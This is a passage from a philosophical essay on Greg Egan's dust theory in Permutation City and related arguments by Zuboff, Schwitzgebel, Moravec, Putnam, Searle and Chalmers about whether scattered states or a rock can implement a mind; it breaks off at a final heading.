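# Greg Egan's dust theory: can a mind consist of scattered computational states?

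## The scrambled simulation in Permutation City

The dust theory is the claim that scattered, unordered events already contain the states of every possible mind, and that this is enough for those minds to have their experiences. The Australian science fiction writer Greg Egan first used the idea in "Dust", a story in the July 1992 issue of *Asimov's*, and then based his novel *Permutation City* (1994) on it. In the novel, a simulated man finds that he cannot tell when, where or in what order computers calculate his states of mind, and he concludes that he does not need the computers.

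Whether he is right matters outside the novel, because many philosophers and scientists share his starting point, computationalism, which holds that running the right computation is enough for a mind, whatever runs it. That view may lead to the dust theory. Egan writes in *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers that he posted in 2007 and revised in 2009, that he takes the idea "not very seriously", but he adds that he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds.

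### A man made of numbers

The prologue of Egan's *Permutation City* takes place in June 2045. Paul Durham wakes in a bedroom and realizes, with horror, that he is a Copy, the novel's word for a conscious computer simulation of a scanned human being. (From here on, "Paul" means the Copy and "Durham" the man outside, as in the novel's dialogue scenes.) The processors that run Paul are in a block of optical crystal in a basement vault, in a city he can't identify. They run him so slowly that a minute of his life takes seventeen minutes outside. Four earlier Copies of Durham shut themselves down within fifteen subjective minutes of waking. Paul tries to do the same and discovers that Durham has disabled the option. Egan (2007), in a synopsis of the novel, calls the Copies guinea pigs for experiments about artificial intelligence, time and causality.

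Some people in the novel doubt that Copies are conscious. These sceptics point out that nobody gets wet when you simulate a hurricane. Computationalists answer that thinking is more like addition, because a simulated sum is still a real sum. Paul has no patience with the dispute, since no human could ever have absolute proof that a Copy is sentient and no Copy could doubt his own sentience. The dust theory assumes that the computationalists are right, so sceptics have no reason to be troubled by it.

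Paul consists of a series of states. A state is the complete condition of a mind or machine at one step, and in his case it is a vast set of numbers describing his brain, his body and the room. The program calculates each state from the one before, normally at intervals of one millisecond of his time. The programmers made tens of thousands of arbitrary coding choices that determine which number represents his blood sugar and which represents the firing of a motor neuron. Nothing in the numbers themselves shows this. To read the computer's memory as a man in an armchair, an outsider needs a mapping, a rule that pairs physical states of the machine with states of the simulation. Paul reflects that without one, someone could spend a lifetime sifting the data and understand none of it, yet he understands it at once, from the inside, without knowing the code.

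### Three experiments

The procedure hardly changes from trial to trial. Paul counts aloud to ten, one number a second. Durham runs a second Copy as a control, feeds both the same sights and sounds, and changes only how the computer runs one of the Copies. He does not tell Paul whether Paul is the control.

In the first experiment, Durham lengthens the interval between the computer's full descriptions of Paul from one millisecond to five, ten, twenty and eventually ten thousand. In the last trial, the computer describes him only at the start and end of the count. Paul counts steadily through the gap. Halfway through, he prods a cut on his forearm, and it stings. He can explain why he will *remember* the sting, since the final state contains the memory, but he thinks pain is more than the memory of pain and wonders where the experience is coming from. His best guess is that the equations are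 too complex to solve in one step, so the computer must generate many partial results, which somehow stand in for the missing moments. Durham later reports that a few tiny discrepancies arose and died away, leaving the two Copies identical.

The second experiment goes back to one-millisecond intervals, which divide ten seconds of Paul's life into ten thousand states, and changes the order in which the computer calculates them. It runs them last to first, then the odd-numbered states before the even, then every tenth state in ten passes, every twentieth in twenty, every hundredth in a hundred, and finally in pseudo-random order. Paul counts from one to ten as usual. He cannot watch anything live, though, because the computer cannot calculate a later state without data on what he will have seen by then. When he insists on seeing Durham's face, Durham has to record himself first.

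The third experiment scatters Paul in space. Durham first runs the model on a single processor cluster in Tokyo as a baseline. He then splits it into five hundred sections on five hundred clusters around the world, and then into a thousand sections on a thousand clusters. Next he divides it by both section and time, into fifty sections and twenty sets of moments, so that at any time only fifty of the thousand clusters are contributing to what Paul calls the present. In the last trial he assigns the pieces to clusters at random. Paul, who feels as if he is standing in a room a few metres wide, stops counting and announces that everything is dust.

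### From any order to no computer

Paul delivers his argument in a rush, and Durham keeps interrupting. Laid out slowly it goes like this:

1. Gaps between the computed states make no difference to Paul's experience. Neither does their order, or the place where a machine computes them.
2. So what binds the states into one experience is the pattern in their contents. Position in the outside world's space and time has nothing to do with it, and neither has the outside world's cause and effect.
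3. A pattern in the contents is the same pattern whatever produced it.
4. So any events with the right contents will do, and no computer is necessary.

Paul then extends the conclusion to everyone else. Without position and order, he argues, the universe is a cloud of random numbers. If his own pattern could assemble itself from events scattered across the planet, the pattern we call the universe could do the same from the cloud, and so could billions of other universes made of the same material. He calls ours one solution to a cosmic anagram. Durham asks where all the leftover letters are. Paul's answer, which is ingenious but a guess, is that they are in quantum randomness, the disorder that physicists find at the smallest scale.

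Even if the experiments went exactly as the novel describes and we grant the first step in full, the move from the second step to the third is a problem. In every trial, machines computed Paul's states from his starting condition by the program's rules. Durham varied when, where and in what order they did this, but he never removed the computation. The closest he came was the ten-second gap in the first experiment. Paul suggests that perhaps the computers did not supply everything and stray events elsewhere filled the gap, but he had already given a more ordinary explanation, the partial results. To get from "scrambled computing is enough" to "no computing is needed", he needs the extra premise that being produced by a lawful process adds nothing to a state. Egan defends this premise by claiming that causality is itself nothing more than correlation between states.

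Paul's speech also conflates two theories that need separate treatment. One is the *large-universe version*, on which the universe is so vast that matter somewhere, perhaps galaxies and ages away, happens to duplicate each mental state. Paul relies on this version when he tells Durham that it is a big universe, with plenty of dust to be him in between descriptions. Each duplicate has the full internal complexity of a brain, or of a computer describing one, but the duplicates are not connected to each other.

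The cloud of random numbers suggests a much less demanding version of the theory, the *mapping version*, on which any events count as the states of a mind under some mapping. For example, a table could pair the first of any ten thousand distinct events with Paul's state at the start of the count, the second with his state a millisecond later, and so on. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) reasons this way in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, an essay whose ideas Egan describes as essentially identical to the dust theory. Moravec argues that an interpretation of a simulation is only a mapping, that a lookup table can serve as the mapping, and that for any situation and any sequence of views, there is a table that turns one into the other.

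The two versions have different weak points, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the other. The large-universe version depends on an assumption about cosmology. The chance of matter falling into any particular brain state is minute, so the universe must be enormous to make up for it. The mapping version would work in a modest universe, perhaps even in a single room, but it requires us to believe that a table nobody has written can make the difference between a mind and moving air.

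### Two flaws in the experiments

Readers began finding fault soon after the book came out, and Egan agrees with much of their criticism. Their first complaint is that to compute Paul's last state first, the machine must get from the beginning of the ten seconds to the end without passing through the middle. Egan concedes that this would almost certainly be impossible for a model of a human brain and body. One reader, Jack Boyce, told him about Hashlife, an algorithm that can sometimes skip huge numbers of steps in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells that switch on and off. Egan doubts that it would help, because the speed-up is uneven and configurations that carry out complex computations are the least likely to benefit.

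Egan instead proposes a repair that treats the ordinary way of representing Paul's states as "canonical". The computer first calculates all the intermediate states in order, but in a "non-canonical" form, such as numbers stored in an unusual scheme or a data layout that thoroughly disguises the shape of the body. Once it reaches the end, it can write out the final state canonically and fill in the earlier ones in whatever order Durham likes. Egan says he left this out because the idea was already complicated enough and he feared losing readers.

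The repair makes the experiments possible, but it raises a dilemma over whether experience depends on how a state is encoded. If it does not, the disguised calculation is already a complete run of Paul in the right order, and he has lived through his ten seconds before the first scrambled state appears. Durham has then never tested a scrambled Paul without first running an orderly one. If experience does depend on the encoding, the disguised run may be mindless, which would make the test clean, but the mapping version loses its premise that the strangest encoding is as good as the plainest. Egan comes near this point when he remarks that if the irrelevance of the representation is obvious, there is no need to do the experiments at all.

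The other complaint is more damaging. Write s(n) for Paul's state after n steps, x(n) for what he sees and hears at that step, and F for the program's rule. Then

s(n+1) = F(s(n), x(n)).

Given the starting state and the inputs, the formula determines the state after ten thousand steps, regardless of when or where a machine does the arithmetic. That final state includes Paul's memory of an unbroken count and the sentence "I felt no different". He would say this whether he had been conscious throughout or the scrambling had stopped his experience entirely and restored it at the end, so his testimony is no evidence of which happened. Comparing him with the control Copy does not help, because the same formula guarantees that the two will agree.

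Egan accepts that the experiments prove nothing. In the novel, Paul grumbles after the first one that solving the same equations in two ways must give the same result. Durham writes (1 + 2) + 3 = 1 + (2 + 3) on the screen and replies that artificial intelligence is an empirical science whose assumptions need testing. Egan's view is that someone obsessed with these ideas might try anyway, in case something surprised him. That is a plausible motive, but the trials are no evidence for the first step of Paul's argument, which, if it stands, rests on computationalism alone. A computationalist who thinks that only the pattern of states matters will accept the step without any experiment, while one who thinks that the states must also produce one another can say that the later trials, if anyone could run them as described, would leave a Copy who falsely remembers having counted.

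### A universe with no yesterday

In the novel's main plot, set in 2050 and after, Durham acts on the theory. By now he remembers having been a Copy many times. Each time, after someone shut the Copy down, he woke as a man of flesh and blood with a different explanation for his memories. Farnell (2000) writes in *Attempting Immortality* that repeated copying has given Durham many pasts as well as many futures. Durham takes these memories as confirmation that a Copy's experience continues in the dust after deletion, though he knows a doctor might take them as a sign of illness.

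To test the theory, Durham sells wealthy Copies a refuge for two million ecus each, commissions a virtual city for them, and hires the programmer Maria Deluca to design the seed of a planet on which life could evolve. All of this goes into a simulated universe called the TVC automaton, after Turing, von Neumann and a fictional Chiang. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that can each be in one of a limited number of conditions. At every tick, the same rule updates every cell according to its condition and those of its neighbours. The TVC rule lets a pattern build more computer around its edges forever. Durham runs the automaton for a minute or two on ordinary hardware and then deletes it. If the theory is right, the inhabitants will notice nothing, because the dust holds all the later states. In the story it works, and a Copy of Maria wakes to find that seven thousand years of subjective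 time have passed.

Even those two minutes seem unnecessary under the theory, because if the dust holds the later states, it holds the first ones too. Durham wants the launch to give him a particular past, one that he can check from the inside and that will prove him sane. He therefore starts the automaton in a Garden-of-Eden configuration, a state that its rule cannot produce from any earlier state. If R is the rule that turns each state of the whole grid into the next, G is a Garden of Eden when there is no state F such that R(F) = G. Suppose Durham later finds himself inside the automaton and traces its history back, tick by tick, to G. The history must stop there, because no earlier state could have produced G. He reasons that this rules out rival explanations and that this is the only history in the dust that accounts for his experience.

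The mathematician Yair Glasner wrote to Egan about a flaw in this reasoning, and Egan added the correction in December 2009. Edward Moore and John Myhill proved that a cellular automaton has Garden-of-Eden configurations if and only if some of its states have more than one possible predecessor. So if some state G has no predecessor, two different states H1 and H2 must satisfy R(H1) = R(H2).

The reason is easiest to see with a finite set of states. If a rule sends each of a hundred states to one of the same hundred but never produces one of them, the hundred states share at most ninety-nine successors, so at least two must lead to the same one. Moore and Myhill proved that the connection also holds on an infinite grid, where simple counting fails. In the extreme case of a rule that switches every cell off, any grid with a lit cell is a Garden of Eden, and the dark grid that follows could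 have come from any grid.

Durham wanted a first moment and an unambiguous trail leading back to it. The theorem does not rule out having both, since his own trail might happen to avoid the ambiguous states. But he cannot infer from the existence of G that his past is unique, because if G has no predecessor, some other states must have several. If he changed the rule so that every state had at most one predecessor, his history would be unambiguous, but the theorem implies there would be no Gardens of Eden, so tracing that history back would never reach a beginning.

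The theorem does not address another difficulty, which is probably worse for the dust theory. Tracing a history back through R assumes that R held all along, but the dust obeys no rule. Some arrangement of the dust should therefore contain a man who comes into existence with perfect records of a Garden of Eden that never happened, and Durham could not tell from his records that he was not that man. Egan grants that the theory should allow any set of experiences. Yet he has Durham's universe eventually break down, which contradicts what he calls the *pure dust theory*, the version in which every arrangement of the dust that contains observers is realised and persists. He wrote this ending to express a dissatisfaction he had never managed to make precise, that our own universe is more coherent than the theory requires.

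### If everything happens anyway

If the dust contains every life a person could lead, it is hard to see why anyone should try to lead a good one. Readers have asked Egan why his characters scheme and worry when, if their theory is right, the same total set of events must happen to versions of them whatever they do. He answered that some people would become passive and others would not, and that he chose the more interesting story. His answer explains the characters' behaviour but does not give them a reason for it.

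Moravec holds that abstract worlds exist in their own right, as Plato thought numbers did, and that a computer running a simulation only lets us view one of them. He recognizes that, on this view, mistreating a person should be no worse than picking a cruel option in a video game. He answers that a choice determines which possible world the chooser must go on living in. He argues that cruelty in the street has consequences that spread and cannot be undone, while the effects of cruelty in a game are mostly reversed once the player forgets it.

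This preserves the ordinary prohibition on hurting people, but oddly bases it only on the offender's future and not on the victim's pain. Moravec concludes that someone who builds a sealed simulation full of people in agony is not necessarily more wicked than a novelist with unhappy characters. He writes, "The suffering preexists in the underlying Platonic worlds; authors merely look on." His remaining objections to running such a simulation are that it may warp those who watch and that the tortured minds might get out.

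The dust theory alone is not enough to establish the conclusion. Even if a certain agony already exists somewhere, running it again could still add to the suffering if a second instance counts separately, and someone could accept everything in Paul's speech and still think that it does. It is also unclear how a choice can select a world if versions of the chooser go on to live in all of them.

For Moravec, Durham and Maria would only be observing lives that already existed, but Egan would hold them responsible for every life that evolved on Maria's planet. His biggest regret about the novel is his uncritical treatment of the plan to let intelligent life evolve there, more than any flaw in Durham's reasoning. Evolving it from micro-organisms would require billions of sentient creatures to live, struggle and die, and he now thinks anyone who really did this would have to be "utterly morally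 bankrupt". He says the same of breeding and killing millions of sentient programs to produce an artificial intelligence.

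## Minds with scattered states: must one state cause the next?

In the large-universe version of the dust theory, the states that Durham's machines had to compute arise by chance, and no state helps to produce another. More than ten years before *Permutation City*, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff asked whether such states could form a mind, in a short story about a brain.

### A brain in billions of baths

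Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) begins with a young man whose body is rotting. His scientist friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath and feed it the patterns of nerve firing that go with pleasant experiences. They hold a "neural theory of experience", according to which brain activity determines what a person experiences. Then a tipsy watchman splits the brain in two. The friends consider connecting the halves by wire or radio, but the signals would arrive slightly late and disrupt the pattern. So they fit each half with a cartridge preprogrammed to deliver the impulses the other half would have sent. The timing is now perfect, but neither half affects the other. The friends soon see no reason to run both halves on the same day.

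One of them, Cassander, protests at every stage as they give up the closeness of the two halves, then the causal connection between them, then their synchronization and finally their position facing each other. He asks whether one of these might be essential to the experience rather than something that usually accompanies it. The others always answer by asking how either half could know the difference. They say that nothing has changed in the structures behind speech and thought, and that a mouth connected to the brain would go on reporting the fun. This reply is weak because the mouth's report would be no better evidence than Paul's testimony was.

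Ten centuries later, each neuron has its own bath and attendant. An attendant named Spoilar reasons that if a fresh neuron can replace a worn one, then one neuron of each type can stand in for all the others like it. If timing doesn't matter either, that neuron need fire only once. Neurons in ordinary heads fire constantly, so he infers that every possible experience is already taking place and the project is pointless. But if so little physical activity provides so much experience, his own experiences are no evidence that he has a brain, or that anyone did the research behind the neural theory. He concludes that physiology "undermines itself" unless he restores some of Cassander's conditions.

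Spoilar's argument shows that anyone who thinks the scattered brain feels something no longer has grounds for the theory that led to that conclusion, though it does not prove that the brain feels nothing. Zuboff leaves open which condition to restore. Closeness and layout are poor candidates, since it is hard to see why longer nerves should matter if the signals still arrived on time. Causal connection is a better candidate, and the friends gave it up when they chose cartridges over wires.

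### From Paris and Rio to the whole universe

Zuboff mainly cuts up a brain in space. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2009), in *The Dust Hypothesis*, cuts up a mind in time, and he turns Egan's idea into an explicit argument:

1. The material of a mind does not matter. Carbon, silicon or magnetic iron will do if the states stand in the right relations to each other and to inputs and outputs.
2. The states can be spread out. A being that exists for only one second in every ten is still conscious, and so is one that is partly in Paris and partly in Rio, with its two parts in constant communication.
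3. Their order by the outside world's clock does not matter, as long as they have the right order in the being's own thinking.
4. Links to the outside world do not matter, since a brain in a vat could have the experience you are having now.
5. So if an equivalent of each of your states exists somewhere, at some time, in any material, then a duplicate of your mind exists.
6. The universe is so vast that it contains all of these equivalents.
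7. So a duplicate of you is spread across space and time, along with a great many other people, some of them alternative versions of you.

Schwitzgebel assumes that the conclusion is absurd and looks for the step to reject. He thinks the argument could work without the claim about order, and that anyone who insists a mind needs an environment can put the relevant part of it in the vat. One could reject the argument at the start, as John Searle would, by denying that the right organization is enough for a mind, but that means giving up computationalism.

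For a computationalist, the suspicious step is from the mind divided between Paris and Rio to the scattered duplicate. A reader named Josh pointed out in the comments that the parts of the divided mind coordinate because they communicate, and said he could not see how bits of dust would do that.

### Is the universe rich enough?

Schwitzgebel suggests that the organization needed for conscious thought may be so complex that even a vast universe contains it only in coherent, brain-like packages. He then wonders whether this underestimates the universe.

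Another commenter, Allen, estimates that your nearest exact copy is 10^(10^29) metres away, which is a one followed by 10^29 zeros. Telescopes can see only about 4 × 10^26 metres. The method is to count possible arrangements of matter. For example, a region the size of the observable universe has room for about 10^115 protons. If each place can be full or empty, there are 2^(10^115) possible arrangements, and a traveller should expect to pass through roughly that many regions before finding one identical to ours. Allen thinks your nearest copy is probably much closer than his estimate, because planets and evolution produce people far more readily than random arrangement does.

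Such distances are no obstacle if space is infinite. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* that an infinite universe is the most straightforward reading of current evidence, since nothing suggests an edge and the part we can see looks geometrically flat. He admits that this is speculative, but if it is right, every arrangement of matter with a nonzero probability presumably occurs infinitely often.

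That would supply all the states the dust theory needs, but it would also supply infinitely many duplicates who live their whole lives intact. The existence of scattered duplicates depends on a further claim about which collections of matter count as a mind, and no amount of space can settle that claim.

### How thin can a slice be?

A commenter named Pete objected to dividing a mind into instantaneous slices. A snapshot of him dancing the Charleston might be exactly like a snapshot of him dancing the Funky Chicken. If that instant alone appeared near Orion, it would make little sense to ask which dance it belonged to. Memory may be similar, because recalling what you wrote a moment ago takes time, and no single instant of the process has to count as remembering. Josh added that experience seems to depend on feedback loops in the brain, which take longer than an instant.

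Allen replied that a complete snapshot would include the speed of every particle and the dancer's intentions, so it would show which dance was coming. But we can predict the next state from the current one only by using the laws that govern how states change, and a slice that vanishes at once never changes according to those laws. It is also odd to include speed in a snapshot of an instant, since we ordinarily define speed by where a thing is just before and just after.

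Schwitzgebel has a better answer, which is to make the slices thicker. If a nanosecond is too short for an experience, a slice could last a second or a minute. A thicker slice is less likely to arise by chance, though this hardly matters in an infinite universe, and it is easier to believe that it contains some experience. The argument works as long as slices of some thickness both arise by chance and contain experience.

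I think this answers Pete's objection, though it makes the theory less radical. A scattered hour made of one-second slices consists of 3,600 brains that each work normally for one second. The only remaining dispute is whether each slice must cause the next.

### Breaks in the chain

Schwitzgebel takes seriously the idea that each slice must cause the next, but he has several cases against it. Swampman, a stock figure in philosophy, comes into existence by freak accident, exactly like a living person. He has no past, yet he seems to have a mind. Lightning might destroy someone just as suddenly. If neither a missing past nor a missing future rules out a mind, perhaps a being with no past or future could have one for a moment. Suppose also that you are destroyed and, purely by chance, a duplicate of you appears elsewhere at the same instant. Schwitzgebel thinks a single stream of experience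 might well pass from one to the other, and he asks whether it would matter deeply to you that the duplicate came about by luck.

He adds a computer version in the comments. A machine running your mind could pause for 999 milliseconds of every second to run other programs. It stores your data during the pause, which might seem to preserve the connection. But something could destroy the machine during a pause, and an identical one could appear by chance.

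To reach the dust theory, Schwitzgebel has to generalize from one lucky coincidence to a sequence made up entirely of them. Allen's version does this explicitly. Chance replaces Swampman after ten minutes, then replaces the replacement after ten seconds, and so on down to arbitrarily short intervals, without any observer noticing.

In the persuasive cases, however, most mental states still cause later ones. Swampman's second thought comes from his first, and the person who replaces you goes on thinking in the normal way. A mind may survive one break in the causal chain, but it does not follow that it could survive a break at every step. Only the momentary being involves almost no causation, and Josh would reject that case. Still, anyone who takes Josh's side must explain how many breaks are too many. Schwitzgebel himself distrusts intuitions about such beings, including the ones he relies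 on here.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a chance duplicate of you would be *you*. Schwitzgebel's later essay suggests that a duplicate in the distant future probably would not be. Loew's *Boltzmannian Immortality* describes the view, held by Campbell and others, that a perfect psychological match is enough for survival even if the match is a coincidence.

Loew also argues that the match may have a cause. If the laws of physics are deterministic and you had not had one of your present thoughts, the physical world would be slightly different now and at every later time. The chance fluctuation that will one day produce your duplicate is so delicate that almost any difference would prevent it. Without the thought, then, that duplicate would never exist, and on a widely accepted test this makes your thought one of its causes.

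If Loew is right, states in the dust may have causal links, but not the kind the theory needs. His argument works only forward in time, so it does not help if a mind's later states occur first. He accepts that, by the same reasoning, the position of the cup on your desk is also a cause of your duplicate. And if your memory had been different, this duplicate would not have had the changed memory, because it would not have existed. Loew replies that your changed memory would then have caused a matching one in some other duplicate, but he concedes that duplicates of you would appear somewhere even without your present thoughts. In a running program, by contrast, a different state would have led, by the same rule, to a different successor. This is close to the causal structure that the philosopher David Chalmers requires of anything that runs a computation.

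### Is causality only correlation?

Egan thinks the demand for a genuine causal link misses the point of the dust theory, which is that causality is nothing more than correlations between states. The idea goes back to David Hume, who denied that we ever find a power in a cause that forces its effect to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) summarizes the view that descends from him in three conditions: a cause *c* is next to its effect *e* in space and time, *c* comes before *e*, and all events of *c*'s type are followed by events of *e*'s type.

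Few theories of causation require less than this one, yet the dust meets none of its conditions. The next state of a scattered mind may be galaxies away and may have occurred a billion years earlier. The regularity is also missing. If a duplicate of your brain lasts long enough, it is followed by its own next state, in the same skull, and not by the state that the dust theory picks out in another galaxy.

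Egan thinks neither nearness nor order matters to a mind, so he could drop both and require only that the states be correlated, meaning that whenever one exists somewhere, so does the other. But in a universe that contains everything, any two states meet this condition. Paul's thought of "four" would be correlated with his thought of "five", but equally with "nine" or a stranger's toothache. Correlated things vary together, and nothing varies if nothing is ever absent. Similarly, anyone with enough shuffled packs of cards can pick out a run from ace to king, but the run comes from the picking, not from how the cards fell.

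Treating a single match as causal raises the problem of one-off causes, a known difficulty for Hume's followers. A meteor presumably killed the dinosaurs, and no later meteor can do so again. But if the meteor was a cause without any regularity, causality is more than correlation, which is the opposite of what Egan needs. Appealing to laws of nature doesn't help either. On the account that John Stuart Mill began and David Lewis developed, laws are the generalizations in whichever true system best balances simplicity against information. A list of where each of Paul's states lies would have to be about as long as the facts it covered, so it would lack the simplicity this account requires.

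Even a perfect regularity may not be enough for causation. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* credits to Jeffrey, a fall in air pressure makes the mercury in a barometer drop and, shortly afterwards, causes a storm. The drop comes before the storm every time but doesn't cause it, and holding the mercury up would not prevent the storm. Some regularity theorists think they can handle this without adding any hidden power. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Baumgartner's theory requires a cause to remain indispensable as we take more factors into account, and the mercury becomes redundant once we include the pressure. So Egan may be right that causality is only a pattern, but the pattern would have to hold across many cases and survive comparison with rival explanations, and the scattered states have no such pattern.

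He would do better to say, as Allen does, that a mind does not need causation at all, only the right relations between the contents of its states. A man's state at the eighth moment contains memories of the first, wherever the two states are and whatever produced them. But the same relation holds between two sufficiently long numbers that describe those states. When Josh asked whether numbers think, Allen said no for now, because they are not physical. Josh then asked why being physical matters, and suspected that any good answer would mention causation. Moravec avoids the problem by accepting that abstract worlds contain minds, but then the argument no longer needs the vast universe.

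### A computer the size of a galaxy

For a computationalist, distance alone does not seem to prevent scattered parts from forming a mind. In *Are mental states nonlocal?*, Stoica (2021) imagines a computer whose parts sit on space stations, each orbiting a different star and holding as little as two bits. The stations exchange electromagnetic signals, so the computer runs its program normally, though processing a single bit may take thousands or millions of years. He reasons that if an ordinary computer can have mental states, this one should too.

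Stoica thinks this ought to worry computationalists. At any instant, the bits are too far apart for light to pass between them, so he asks how they could ground one unified experience at that instant. He concludes that classical computation can't ground such an experience, but that quantum physics might. His argument assumes that mental states exist at an instant, which Pete and Josh deny, and Stoica recognizes that a reader may reply that experiences have a duration. The durations would be enormous here because the computer is slow, but a Copy doesn't notice how slowly it is run.

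The thought experiment gives the dust theory less support than it may seem to, because Stoica's stations, like Durham's thousand clusters, still send each other their results. Both cases show at most that a mind can survive being spread out, which Schwitzgebel already allowed in his Paris and Rio example. They don't show whether a mind can survive losing the connections between its parts.

Another of Stoica's puzzles is harder for the dust theory than for its opponents. If other stations nearby hold bits that are not part of the computer, what makes some bits belong to the mind and not others? Stoica doubts that the signals can settle this, but they at least allow a possible answer: a bit belongs if changing it would change what the others go on to do. Without the signals, that answer is unavailable, and there is no reason to choose one selection of bits over another. Stoica points out that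 a station could store its bits as coins on a table, or in the position of any object on board, so a computationalist may have to accept that countless overlapping parts of the universe each support a separate mind.

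## The rock that runs every program: does dust compute?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam came closest to proving the mapping version of the dust theory, on which any events can count as the states of a mind, though he meant his proof as an attack on computationalism. He had done more than anyone to establish computationalism in the 1960s and 1970s, as Bishop and Nasuto (2026) recall in *From Maps to Metabolism*, but by 1988 he had turned against it. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. If he was right, computationalists may have to accept that rocks have minds.

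### Seven minutes in a rock

Putnam's proof concerns finite-state automata, which are machines with a limited number of states and a table that determines which state follows which. He begins with machines that take no input. His example has two states, A and B, and alternates between them, so in seven steps it goes through ABABABA. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out how a rock does the same between 12:00 and 12:07:

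1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical condition twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it.
2. Divide the seven minutes into seven intervals. Let s1 stand for all the conditions the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 for those in the second, and so on up to s7. By step 1, none of these overlap.
3. Define a physical state *a* as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and a physical state *b* as "s2 or s4 or s6".
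4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B. The rock has now gone through ABABABA.

The same method works for any object that keeps changing and any automaton without input. Paul is such an automaton during one of his scrambled counts, because Durham had fixed in advance what Paul would see and hear.

Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is not a real state. He doubts that anyone can draw the objective line between natural and unnatural states that the objection requires. The line must be objective if having a mind is an objective matter.

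### A wall, a clock and a very long table

Two years after Putnam's book, John Searle claimed in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

Searle thinks a stricter definition of computation could probably block this result. His more basic objection is that zeros and ones, unlike mass, are not physical features, so someone has to assign them. A flock of pigeons trained to peck in the right order could serve as a computer, but not as a carburettor, because a carburettor must produce a particular physical effect.

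Moravec accepts the conclusion that Putnam and Searle find absurd. He writes that an ordinary clock simulates a complex world if you read it with a playbook that describes the world's condition at each tick. With another playbook, the jostling atoms of a rock are a self-aware mind, which makes complete sense to itself even if nobody outside ever finds the right reading. He then argues that the clock is unnecessary, since a reader can turn the playbook's pages at any pace.

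To write the playbook for Paul's count, someone would first have to work out Paul's states, which means computing him. The clock supplies only a series of distinct moments to attach them to, and the numbers from one to ten thousand would do as well. Moravec makes a similar point about a library of all possible books in alphabetical order. Finding a book there takes as much effort as writing it, because the reader must choose every letter. As a Platonist about minds, he accepts this. A computationalist who thinks minds depend on what matter does needs a reason to reject the playbook.

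### What the rock would have done

Chalmers offers such a reason. He argues that Putnam has shown only that the rock matches one run of the automaton, which is much less than implementing it. On Chalmers's definition, a physical system implements an automaton if there is a mapping f from its physical states onto the automaton's states such that, for every transition P → Q in the automaton's table, whenever the system is in a physical state p with f(p) = P, this causes it to enter a state q with f(q) = Q.

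The definition covers what would happen as well as what does. The rock fails it partly because its actual transitions are flukes. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*, and Putnam's mapping doesn't assign a state to that condition. The rock also fails because an automaton's table usually includes transitions that a particular run never uses. If the table also contains C → D and D → E, a system implements it only if it would have gone to D had it been in C. Putnam's mapping doesn't assign any condition of the rock to C.

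Putnam anticipated a complaint about counterfactuals, and replied that counterfactuals depend on vague judgements about which possible worlds resemble ours. Chalmers answers that he needs no such judgements, only that the system go from state p to state q however it came to be in p, just as gravity acts on any two masses, not only those that meet between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

### A clock, a dial and a diary

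Chalmers then shows that his own definition is still too easy to satisfy. He imagines a rock with a *clock* and a *dial*. The clock is any part that reliably passes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and radioactive decay might serve as one. The dial is a part that can have many settings and stays where someone puts it, such as a mark on the surface.

[i, j] means that the clock is at tick i and the dial is at setting j. The dial is actually at 1, so the rock goes through [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on, which we map to A, B, A and so on. For the states this run doesn't use, we use another dial setting, mapping [1,2] to C, [2,2] to D and [3,2] to E. Now, if the rock had been in C, it would have gone to D, because the clock would have ticked. Apart from a technicality about the last tick, every transition in the table is reliable. Most objects probably contain a clock and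 a dial, and so implement every automaton that takes no input.

Chalmers concludes that such automata are the wrong kind of machine to describe a mind. Each of their states has only one possible successor, while a person could have responded differently if events had been different. He writes that a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he does, but it would not be a cognitive system.

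The clock method fails for automata that take inputs, because the clock ticks on in the same way whatever anyone does to the rock. Suppose the system instead has an *input memory*, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. For each memory state, we work out which state the automaton would have reached after those inputs, and we map the memory state to that state. With a dial to cover the automaton's other starting points, the system then implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour as the system.

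For example, one machine prints zero whatever number it receives. Another tests whether the number is prime and then prints zero in either case. If we add a dial and a diary to the first machine, it satisfies the definition for the second, though it never tests anything. Similarly, two people who behave alike would share all their mental states as long as each carried a video camera and a dial. Rocks no longer qualify, since they don't behave like people, but the definition puts almost no constraint on what happens inside a person.

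### Ten switches

Chalmers traces the problem to treating each state as having no internal structure. He replaces the finite-state automaton with a *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose state is a list of parts [S1, S2, ..., Sn]. Its rule determines each part's next value from the current values of the parts and any input. To implement it, a system must have a distinct physical region for each part, and the regions must affect one another as the rule requires.

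An automaton made of ten on/off switches has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states. A run of seven steps passes through only a handful of them, but a system that implements the automaton must go to the correct next state from every one of the 1,024. To find this automaton in a rock, someone must choose ten regions and decide which conditions count as "on" for each. The third region is "on" in 512 of the total states, and it must play its proper role in all of them. The labels can no longer be chosen afterward to fit whatever the rock did.

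Chalmers admits that one form of cheating still works in principle. If every part records the complete previous state of all the parts, each record is unique, and a mapping can again label it as needed. But a system with three parts then triples in size at every step, so after a hundred steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times as large. A system with ten parts would be 10^100 times as large. Even an infinite universe could not sustain this growth for long. Because nothing spreads faster than light, the volume a system can occupy grows at most with the cube of the time available, and exponential growth soon exceeds that. Chalmers thinks his definition should exclude even these hypothetical systems, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

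### Chalmers on Egan's dust

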